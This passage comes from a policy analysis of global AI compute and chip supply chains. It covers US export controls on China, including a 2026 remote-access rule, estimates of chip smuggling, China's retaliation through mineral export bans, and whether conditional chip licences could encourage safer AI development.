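- Meta Superintelligence Labs used about 1 million (0.61 to 1.64 million).

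The evidence behind these numbers is uneven. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, which Epoch used to estimate its number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gave nearly the same number, 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. For DeepMind, Epoch had to guess how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other uses.

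xAI has another 600,000 to 700,000, which brings the total for the five developers to a little over 6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's working stock at about 16 million if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six, and concludes that the five probably used less than half. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and much else. A safety norm aimed only at frontier developers would leave more than half of the world's compute uncovered, though the same few owners hold much of it.

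### Why estimates of China's share differ

| Estimate | China's compute | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner, end of 2025 | Just over 5% of the world total | Recorded purchases by Chinese companies |
| Epoch AI, by location, since 2022 | About 10% of the world total | Customs records and domestic production |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 million H100-equivalents | Domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services |

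The 5% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates elsewhere at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 would raise the Chinese share to 8–9%. The data also covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, so it misses those from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

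The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, also counts the compute that Chinese customers rent abroad, about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the institute's findings. The world's stock was roughly 20 million at the end of 2025. If it has kept growing at its recent pace, 4.6 million would be about a tenth of it. So the estimates mostly agree when they cover the same compute. The distinction still matters for enforcement, because a foreign cloud company can switch off the rented compute but not the rest.

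### From lithography machine to data centre

Making more compute takes a chain of suppliers in several countries, starting with chip designers. Nvidia and Google design their chips in the United States and own no chip factories, while Huawei designs its Ascend series in China. Each company is subject to its own government's laws. A country without access to American designs could turn to Huawei, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

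TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, manufactures Nvidia's designs. Taiwan's government can restrict TSMC's exports. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. Epoch expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead as both improve. Even with its own engineers and established suppliers, TSMC needs years to move production. It announced its first factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

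SMIC's main obstacle is lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which print the finest patterns. ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export these machines, and the government has not let it sell any to China. Chip makers began using the machines at scale in about 2019, about 13 years after ASML delivered its first prototypes. Epoch does not expect China to make its own advanced machines until after 2030. Until then, SMIC can use older machines and repeat the printing step many times, but this is slower and costs more.

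A chip factory also needs machines that deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply many of these. Both governments license exports. These tools are somewhat easier to replace than ASML's because most types have several makers, but a factory has to test every substitute before relying on it.

Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed it data quickly. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity, and Chinese HBM is two generations behind. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in one package, another step that relies heavily on Taiwan.

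Data centres are the easiest part to replace. They need land, power and cooling, and China has plenty of all three. Huawei's data centres in Inner Mongolia take about two years from the start of work on the building's shell to full operation.

The United States has legal authority over parts of this supply chain outside its borders. Its foreign direct product rule lets it require a licence for goods made abroad with American technology or tools. Few advanced chip factories could operate without these, so the United States can restrict some sales by Taiwanese and South Korean companies. It still depends on those companies' governments to help detect violations, and on the Dutch government to restrict ASML machines that American rules don't cover.

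### Huawei's output and the Horinger data centre

Huawei shows what a large, well-funded company can do after losing access to parts of this chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip performs about half as many operations as an H100, so the gap in compute is much wider. Epoch's estimates are equivalent to 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's range.

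The 880,000 flatters China's own industry. Epoch's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips depends on where the memory comes from:

- About 750,000 use a slower memory that Chinese suppliers can make.
- About 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025.
- About 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- About 80,000 use other smuggled HBM.

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's domestic HBM supply for 2028 would raise that year's figure to about 11%. Huawei's share would be higher if measured by memory bandwidth, with chips using Chinese HBM providing the equivalent of 3.2% of Nvidia's total in 2028.

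SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, calculated that SMIC could make enough processors for tens of millions of Ascend chips a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. This is consistent with Epoch's analysis, because the processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to become finished AI chips. HBM supply is therefore the main limit on Huawei's output, which could rise quickly if Chinese memory makers did better than expected. Epoch's optimistic calculation for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still only 12 to 18% of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

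Epoch's 2026 study independently estimated how many chips are in Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Researchers counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, then estimated the site's electrical power from how much heat the equipment could remove. They used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that they checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type.

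The Huawei Horinger data centre has 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Official Chinese figures are hard to compare with these. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that local authorities put the wider Horinger zone at about 150,000 petaflops. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, but the figure is given without the precision of those operations. If they are 8-bit, the whole zone has about 76,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Epoch finds at Huawei's campus alone. If they are 16-bit, which chips perform about half as fast, the zone has twice that. A treaty limiting compute would have the same problem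 unless it defined the unit.

China also may not fully use the chips it has. The technology company Tencent estimated that Chinese computing centres used less than 30% of their graphics processors' capacity on average, ABC Color reports. DeepSeek, one of the country's leading developers, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips, equal to about 80,000 H100s. Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, which relays a Bloomberg report that neither company has confirmed, says DeepSeek intends to use them mainly to run models, and not at first to train large new ones.

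### Why new supply matters more than the existing stock

The world's AI compute grows so quickly that old chips soon make up a small part of it. If the total grows 2.5-fold each year, a country that has 10% of it and loses all access to new chips will have 4% after one year and 1.6% after two.

The growth rate is realistic. The 2.5 in Epoch AI's *AI chips* is the growth in compute sold each quarter, but the total stock grew almost as fast. It was 2.6 times as large in mid-2026 as a year earlier, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). More than 60% of all AI compute was therefore less than a year old. Epoch estimates that capacity for running AI agents, which depends more on memory and connections between chips, grew by a factor of 4.6. A country that held 10% of that capacity and added none would hold about 2.2% a year later.

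The calculation assumes that the country makes no chips, smuggles none in and retires none. Retirement would make its position worse. The other two can be included by writing *a* for its starting share, *w* for the world's yearly growth factor and *m* for the share of new chips it can still make or obtain. After *n* years its share is:

*a*/*w*ⁿ + *m*(1 − 1/*w*ⁿ)

With *m* at 3%, the share is 5.8% after one year and 4.1% after two. With *m* at 1%, it is 4.6% and then 2.4%. The first term soon becomes negligible, so the share approaches *m* and the original stock hardly matters. A few percentage points of *m*, gained through smuggling or a relaxed licence, would therefore account for most of the compute the target will have. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until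 2028 or 2029.

Even as its share falls, however, the country keeps its old chips, and better algorithms will let it do more with them. If its compute was enough to train a dangerous model last year, it still is. Cutting off supply would mainly keep a target from matching the leaders in later years. That makes it a strong penalty for a government that wants to compete, but a poor way to stop a training run already under way. The share would also fall more slowly if the boom slowed. If world compute grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the share would still be 4.4% after two years.

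### Control of a hub and what can be seen from it

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a state can gain power from its position in an economic network. Many networks run through a few hubs. If a hub is on a state's territory or within its legal reach, and the state has suitable laws and agencies, it can deny others access to the hub (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect").

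Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European law, after heavy American pressure. Governments could therefore use SWIFT both to see a target's transactions and to stop them.

The chokepoint part of this account fits the chip supply chain well. A few companies control several of the steps, and the foreign direct product rule gives the United States legal reach over some that take place abroad. But the chain has hubs in several countries, and the United States also depends on hubs abroad. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The United States is still exposed, most obviously to a crisis over Taiwan.

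The panopticon effect applies poorly to AI chips. Every payment passes through SWIFT, but a chip passes through the supply chain once and then works for years without contacting its maker. Export licences name the intended recipient but reveal little about how the chip is used afterwards. Epoch's researchers needed satellite images to estimate the contents of one Chinese data centre. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would require suppliers to verify their customers' identities.

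Cloud companies are closer to SWIFT in this respect, because a customer's work runs on their machines the whole time. They can see who pays and how much capacity each customer uses. A government that cut a developer off from foreign clouds would lose this information, and the developer would have to move its work to domestic data centres that are harder to observe. In the earlier model, control of the chip supply raises *L*, the loss from a sanction, much more than it raises *p*, the chance of detecting a breach.

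Farrell and Newman's hubs are also hard to leave because everyone else uses them. Nvidia has a similar advantage because most developers already know its software. But most chokepoints in the chip supply chain last because their products are hard to make, and a rival with enough time and money may learn to make them. Chinese developers who can't buy enough Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, which helps Huawei find and fix the chips' faults.

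The table below shows who could withhold what. It covers legal or practical power, not willingness, and those who have the power are often unwilling to use it. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, for example, could each do serious damage to the American AI industry, but all three rely on the United States for their security.

| Actor | What it can withhold | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| United States | American-designed chips, American tools, and many foreign goods made with American technology | Foreign developers, cloud companies and chip factories |
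| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, parts and servicing | Chip factories abroad, including TSMC and SMIC |
| Japan | Chip-making tools and materials | Chip factories abroad |
| Taiwan | Advanced manufacturing and packaging | Nvidia, Google and other chip designers |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Chip designers in the United States and China |
| China | Huawei's chips, critical minerals and access to its market | Chinese developers, foreign manufacturers and foreign sellers |
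| Nvidia and other chip designers | New chips, software updates and support | Cloud companies and developers that buy from them |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies | Rented compute | OpenAI, Anthropic and customers abroad |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to their models, but almost no hardware | Businesses and individual users |

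## Chip export controls and China's retaliation

The United States has used its position in the chip supply chain mainly against China, for military and commercial reasons. It has not so far used chip controls to punish a breach of an AI safety norm. The controls are still the best evidence of how much compute gets through when one state tries to cut off a rival, how consistently the state imposing the controls acts, and how the rival retaliates.

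### How the United States cuts off a buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It usually requires sellers to hold a licence and announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under the October 2023 rules, summarised in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), an application to sell advanced AI chips in China faced a "presumption of denial", which made the licence requirement close to a ban. An application for Saudi Arabia or Vietnam faced a presumption of approval.

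Those rules also require sellers anywhere to get a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Otherwise a Chinese company could buy through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The foreign direct product rule can reach even products that are made abroad, contain no American parts and never enter the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that such a product can still need an American licence because the factory used American designs, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule to foreign-made chip-making machines going to China or to certain blacklisted factories, if they contain even one American integrated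 circuit. BIS presumes that every such machine does.

BIS can also put a particular organisation on its Entity List. Exporters then need a licence for any transaction involving it, and Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025) notes that in most cases this amounts to an export ban. Of these tools, the Entity List is closest to a sanction as defined in the opening section, because BIS can add a company for something it did and remove it later. In September 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the list's restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations.

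The United States still needs allies to make its chip controls work. In 2023 BIS added more chip-making equipment to its controls, apparently to match recent Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Members of Congress have since proposed bills to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers, as Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports. These bills suggest that American jurisdiction over foreign machines isn't enough on its own.

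Taiwan matters because its factories could make chips that Chinese companies design. Under a rule from November 2026, a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. Designers based in Taiwan and closely allied countries can qualify as authorised, but Israeli designers can't, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This part of the rule works only if Taiwanese foundries find out who their customers really are. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* claims that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have already suspended some shipments to China, but it names neither the companies nor a source.

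### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The main purpose of the November rule was to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. The 2023 rules restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not make clear whether this covered renting out a chip's computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). By October 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI compute, as reported in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

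BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments.

Its central provision, section 744.24, applies to anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips or servers, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they know the hardware is going to a data centre where companies from Macau or the embargoed countries can use, or will be able to use, over 12 million TPP in total. BIS reviews applications case by case.

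TPP stands for total processing performance. BIS calculates it from the manufacturer's figures:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition in each multiply-accumulate. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by that gives 757.96, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. TechCrunch rounded this to 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With Nvidia's newer chips, 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough.

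Multiplying by bit length avoids the ambiguity in the official figures for the Horinger zone, because a chip that performs half as many operations at 16 bits as at 8 bits has the same TPP at either length.

The threshold is very low for a measure aimed at a technological race. OpenAI alone was using about 2,300 times that much compute at the end of 2025. BIS adds up all covered companies' access, so ten Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would together put a data centre over the threshold. Splitting the chips between sites that share work over a network doesn't avoid the threshold, because BIS counts "linked data centers" as one.

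Most of the rule's practical effect comes from the customer checks it requires. An exporter must get the data centre's own records of who its customers are and whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't provide these records, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company.

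A data-centre operator that bought its chips to serve permitted customers needs a licence before it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American companies get no exception for the data centres they run abroad. The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there were never exported. A Chinese company could still rent compute in Virginia, where the US government could monitor it and cut it off more easily than in Malaysia.

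The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the parties, products and quantities, according to National Law Review (2026). A separate licence requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower export-control status, and BIS could blacklist the foreign companies involved, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

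Data centres that were already renting significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those without one by then must drop those customers or risk fines, criminal charges or blacklisting, Mint reports. The one exception is for systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The operator may not use that compute for anything else, and BIS must receive a filing about the arrangement.

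WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of this rule, because BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. The bill passed the House of Representatives but has not become law. A successful lawsuit could remove parts of the rule.

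BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule. It now holds that exporting chips "for an entity" in China always included supplying a data centre that mainly serves a Chinese company, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review describes the effect as retroactive. A company that followed the earlier advice and openly rented out its chips may now be in violation. This weakens assurance, because other companies have reason to doubt that complying with the current rules will protect them later.

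### What still reaches China

Smuggling has supplied perhaps a third of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It estimates the total in two ways, from the chips diverted out of legitimate supply chains and from the smuggled chips that reached users in China.

For the first estimate, the researchers collected allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the second adjustment. They guessed that about 25% of smuggling had been detected, with a range of 10 to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents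 had reached China, for example, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10% and less than 190,000 at 80%.

The second estimate starts with China's grey market, where selling such chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first method. Combining the two gave the final median of 660,000.

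The methods' rough agreement is encouraging, but two disputed cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged quantity. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the indictment, they state only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

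Estimates from the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk fall in a similar range. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the Center's figures and Epoch based its grey-market model on the Center's.

Trade records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers declaring a different product or destination when leaving Malaysia would produce such a gap. At the same ratio of compute to price as in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap can't prove smuggling, but it makes the lower end of Epoch's range more plausible.

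Prosecutors move more slowly than AI developers. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. In November 2026 the Justice Department was still investigating, as were Singapore and Malaysia. A prosecution may deter the next smuggler, but a developer could train several models on smuggled chips while investigators build a case. Mint reports that the US is now sending more export-control officers to its embassies. This might increase the share of smuggling that is detected.

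In the model, smuggling lowers *L*, the target's loss. The base example stopped working once the target could recover 31% of that loss. Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, but that figure isn't comparable to the 31% because it is a share of the compute China has. Without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought far more chips than they have now, so smuggling may have replaced only a small part of what they lost.

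The gap between American and Chinese models is limited evidence of how well the controls work. In September, Trump put the American lead at a year or more. Chinese developers also have much less money. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A shortage of chips could contribute to both gaps by limiting how large a model a company can train and how many customers it can serve. But American companies would probably lead in revenue even without export controls, and that revenue may account for some of their technical lead.

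### Reversals in Washington

Since January 2025 the US government has changed direction on chip controls repeatedly.

| Date | American decision | Effect on controls |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
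| July 2025 | Lifts the restriction on the H20 | Looser |
| September 2025 | Adopts the Affiliates Rule | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Ends the presumption of denial for chips such as the H200 | Looser |
| 9 November 2026 | Extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Looser |
| 16 November 2026 | Releases the remote-access rule | Tighter |

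The government abandoned or suspended each of the first three tightening measures within about four months. A Chinese company deciding whether to give up its rented chips in Malaysia could reasonably wonder whether the fourth will last longer.

The most ambitious chip export control was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with generous terms for 18 close partners and national quotas for many other countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It would also have controlled the weights of advanced AI models. The Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule just as companies were due to start complying, and did not replace it for eighteen months. The November rule formally rescinds it, including the control on model weights. That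 control would have been more useful for AI safety than most chip rules because it applied to finished models.

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within earlier export limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The licence requirement of April 2025 stopped the trade. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China over the next three months. Washington lifted the requirement in July, and Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

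The H200 is a stronger chip, with the same TPP as the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips sold to China. The conditions in the Federal Register cap total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own remote users. Trump defended such sales on the day the remote-access rule came out, saying that "selling the other chips is a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

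The US government openly suspended the Affiliates Rule, an export control, in exchange for trade concessions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) first suspended it until 9 November 2026, after Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in South Korea. BIS then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 to match the extended truce, and National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) observes that the rule's future may depend on trade diplomacy as much as on compliance policy.

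Officials also disagreed about the remote-access rule. BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS is part of the Commerce Department. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension, said he understood both sides, and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

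The timing makes it harder to tell how committed the government is. The rule came out days after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive over his relationship with a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed. A week later Trump helped Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, get his job back. The scandal may have sped up the rule but didn't prompt it, since The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported on the drafting before the resignation.

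All this lowers *q*, the target's estimate of the chance that the sender will act, but more for some threats than for others. The ban on selling China the most advanced chips has stayed in place since 2022 under two presidents. The reversals have mostly concerned older chips, subsidiaries and third countries. Washington will probably keep its best chips from China, but its other controls are hard to predict.

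The remote-access rule could also help American companies, which are short of data centres. Mint suggests that they could take over the Malaysian capacity that Chinese customers have to give up. If so, enforcing the rule might cost the United States very little, which is an unusual advantage for a country imposing export controls. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Mint that the rule would be "a pretty big shift" even with half-hearted enforcement.

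### Minerals and the trade truce

China can retaliate through its control of minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US estimates for 2025 that China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, and is the leading producer of germanium.

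Beijing began restricting sales of some of these minerals in 2023. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused American shortages and that some companies rerouted shipments through third countries. Some of the minerals therefore still reached the United States, much as restricted chips still reach China.

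China's export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in magnets, electronics and weapons, proved more powerful. China restricted seven of them in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world, and broadened the controls in October. The Straits Times says the controls helped pressure Washington into backing down. Trump and Xi reached their truce at the end of October. In November, China suspended the October controls and the minerals ban for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule.

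The minerals suspension was due to expire on 27 November 2026, eleven days after BIS released the remote-access rule. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had warned it would take countermeasures if the United States enforced the new restrictions. The foreign ministry called the rule "a typical example of economic coercion". Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, without announcing anything new.

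On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension by two months, to 27 January 2027. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that exporters still need licences and that the ban on sales to American military users stays in force. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told the broadcaster that China had extended the suspension of measures aimed at the United States but kept its export-control system.

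In The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. He said China's response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies and that it had "many options". Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a confrontation before the Communist Party's leadership congress in 2027.

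The extension therefore doesn't show that China's threat was empty. China had threatened to respond to enforcement, and there had been little of it by late November because data centres still had most of their 90 days left. A short extension also makes the threat easy to maintain. Every two months, Beijing can decide again whether to restore the ban, and American officials have to consider that when they decide how strictly to treat Malaysian data centres.

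The truce expires on 10 January, along with China's pause on the wider rare-earth controls and the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule. The minerals suspension ends on 27 January. Data centres will not have to hold licences or drop their Chinese customers until about three weeks after that, so China will probably have to renew or end its concessions before it sees whether the United States seriously enforces the licence requirement. The United States has also announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, so a breakdown in January might have nothing to do with chips.

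### Who would suffer more

Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, which seems to favour Washington. Epoch traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and modelled a crisis over Taiwan and a break in trade between the United States and China.

The ratio measures economic damage from losing chips, but it is a limited guide to who would win a dispute. Input-output tables describe the links between industries at the time the tables were compiled, so they poorly capture how companies would find substitutes over several years, as Chinese companies have strong reasons to do. The estimate also covers the whole economy, in which cars and phones count for much more than AI training. Most importantly, China could retaliate by withholding something other than chips, such as a cheap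 mineral that can stop an expensive production line if nobody else makes enough of it.

The sender's decision also doesn't depend on which side loses more. In the earlier example, enforcement brought the sender a gain of 12 and a loss of 4, so it would hold back if it expected to lose more than 8 from retaliation, whether the target would lose 10 or 100. In 2025 the United States eased its measures under pressure from China's rare-earth controls even though, by Epoch's measure, it was the less exposed country. China's greater exposure gives it a reason to avoid a complete break, but retaliation well short of that may be enough to make Washington reconsider a particular rule.

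China's case is a warning for smaller countries that might want to enforce safety norms. China's threats matter because it dominates the supply of several materials that its rival needs, and most governments have no comparable leverage.

### Could safer conduct earn relief?

Under the remote-access rule, BIS considers where a customer's parent company is based, how much compute the customer uses and, for the recommender exception, what the system does. None of these tests concerns safety. BIS came somewhat closer to a safety condition in May 2025, before the rule, when it warned foreign companies not to train models for Chinese companies if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Companies that did so could be added to the Entity List. But the warning still depended partly on the customer's nationality.

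If a Chinese developer wants Nvidia's best chips, the chance that it will be cut off whatever it does (*g*) is therefore close to 1, so even severe controls give it no reason to be careful.

BIS could change this with its existing legal powers. It already reviews licences for data centres with Chinese customers case by case, and it has attached detailed conditions to its H200 licences. It could license a Malaysian data centre to serve a Chinese developer on condition that the developer allowed outside testing of its models and reported serious incidents, and revoke the licence if the developer broke those conditions. This would work better with rented compute than with exported chips, because the operator can switch off rented compute.

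Suppose, using the invented numbers from earlier, that conditional licences brought *g* down to 0.2, with *B* still at 10, *p* at 0.5, *f* at 0.05 and *L* at 40. If the developer put *q* at 0.8, the left side would be 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.8 × 40 = 11.5, and it would comply. If American reversals had led it to put *q* at 0.5, the left side would be 7.2, and it wouldn't. To secure compliance, Washington would have to be more reliable both in punishing breaches and in leaving compliant developers alone. The compute on offer would also have to be valuable enough to keep *L* that high.

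American politics makes such an offer unlikely for now. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the remote-access rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Someone who holds that view has little reason to relax the controls for a cautious Chinese laboratory, because its models could serve the Chinese army just as well as a reckless laboratory's. Safety conditions would help only if American officials worried more about a Chinese developer's recklessness than about its capability.

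A more sceptical argument is that the United States has already used up its leverage. It can't threaten to take away chips it already withholds. Years of controls have also pushed China to build its own supply, and each Huawei chip that works well enough weakens the next threat. Beijing's decision to restrict the H20 after Washington had cleared it for sale suggests that the Chinese government sometimes values independence above extra compute. An offer to ease the controls would also work only if Chinese officials believed the relief would last, and they have watched Washington change the rules nine times in under two years.

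This argument is right about threats but goes too far about rewards. Withheld chips can still be an inducement, and they remain valuable because world compute is growing so fast that access to this year's supply matters more than everything delivered before. China's domestic output is still small by comparison. The United States could therefore use chips as an incentive for Chinese developers for several more years, though it would give up part of the lead that the controls were meant to protect.

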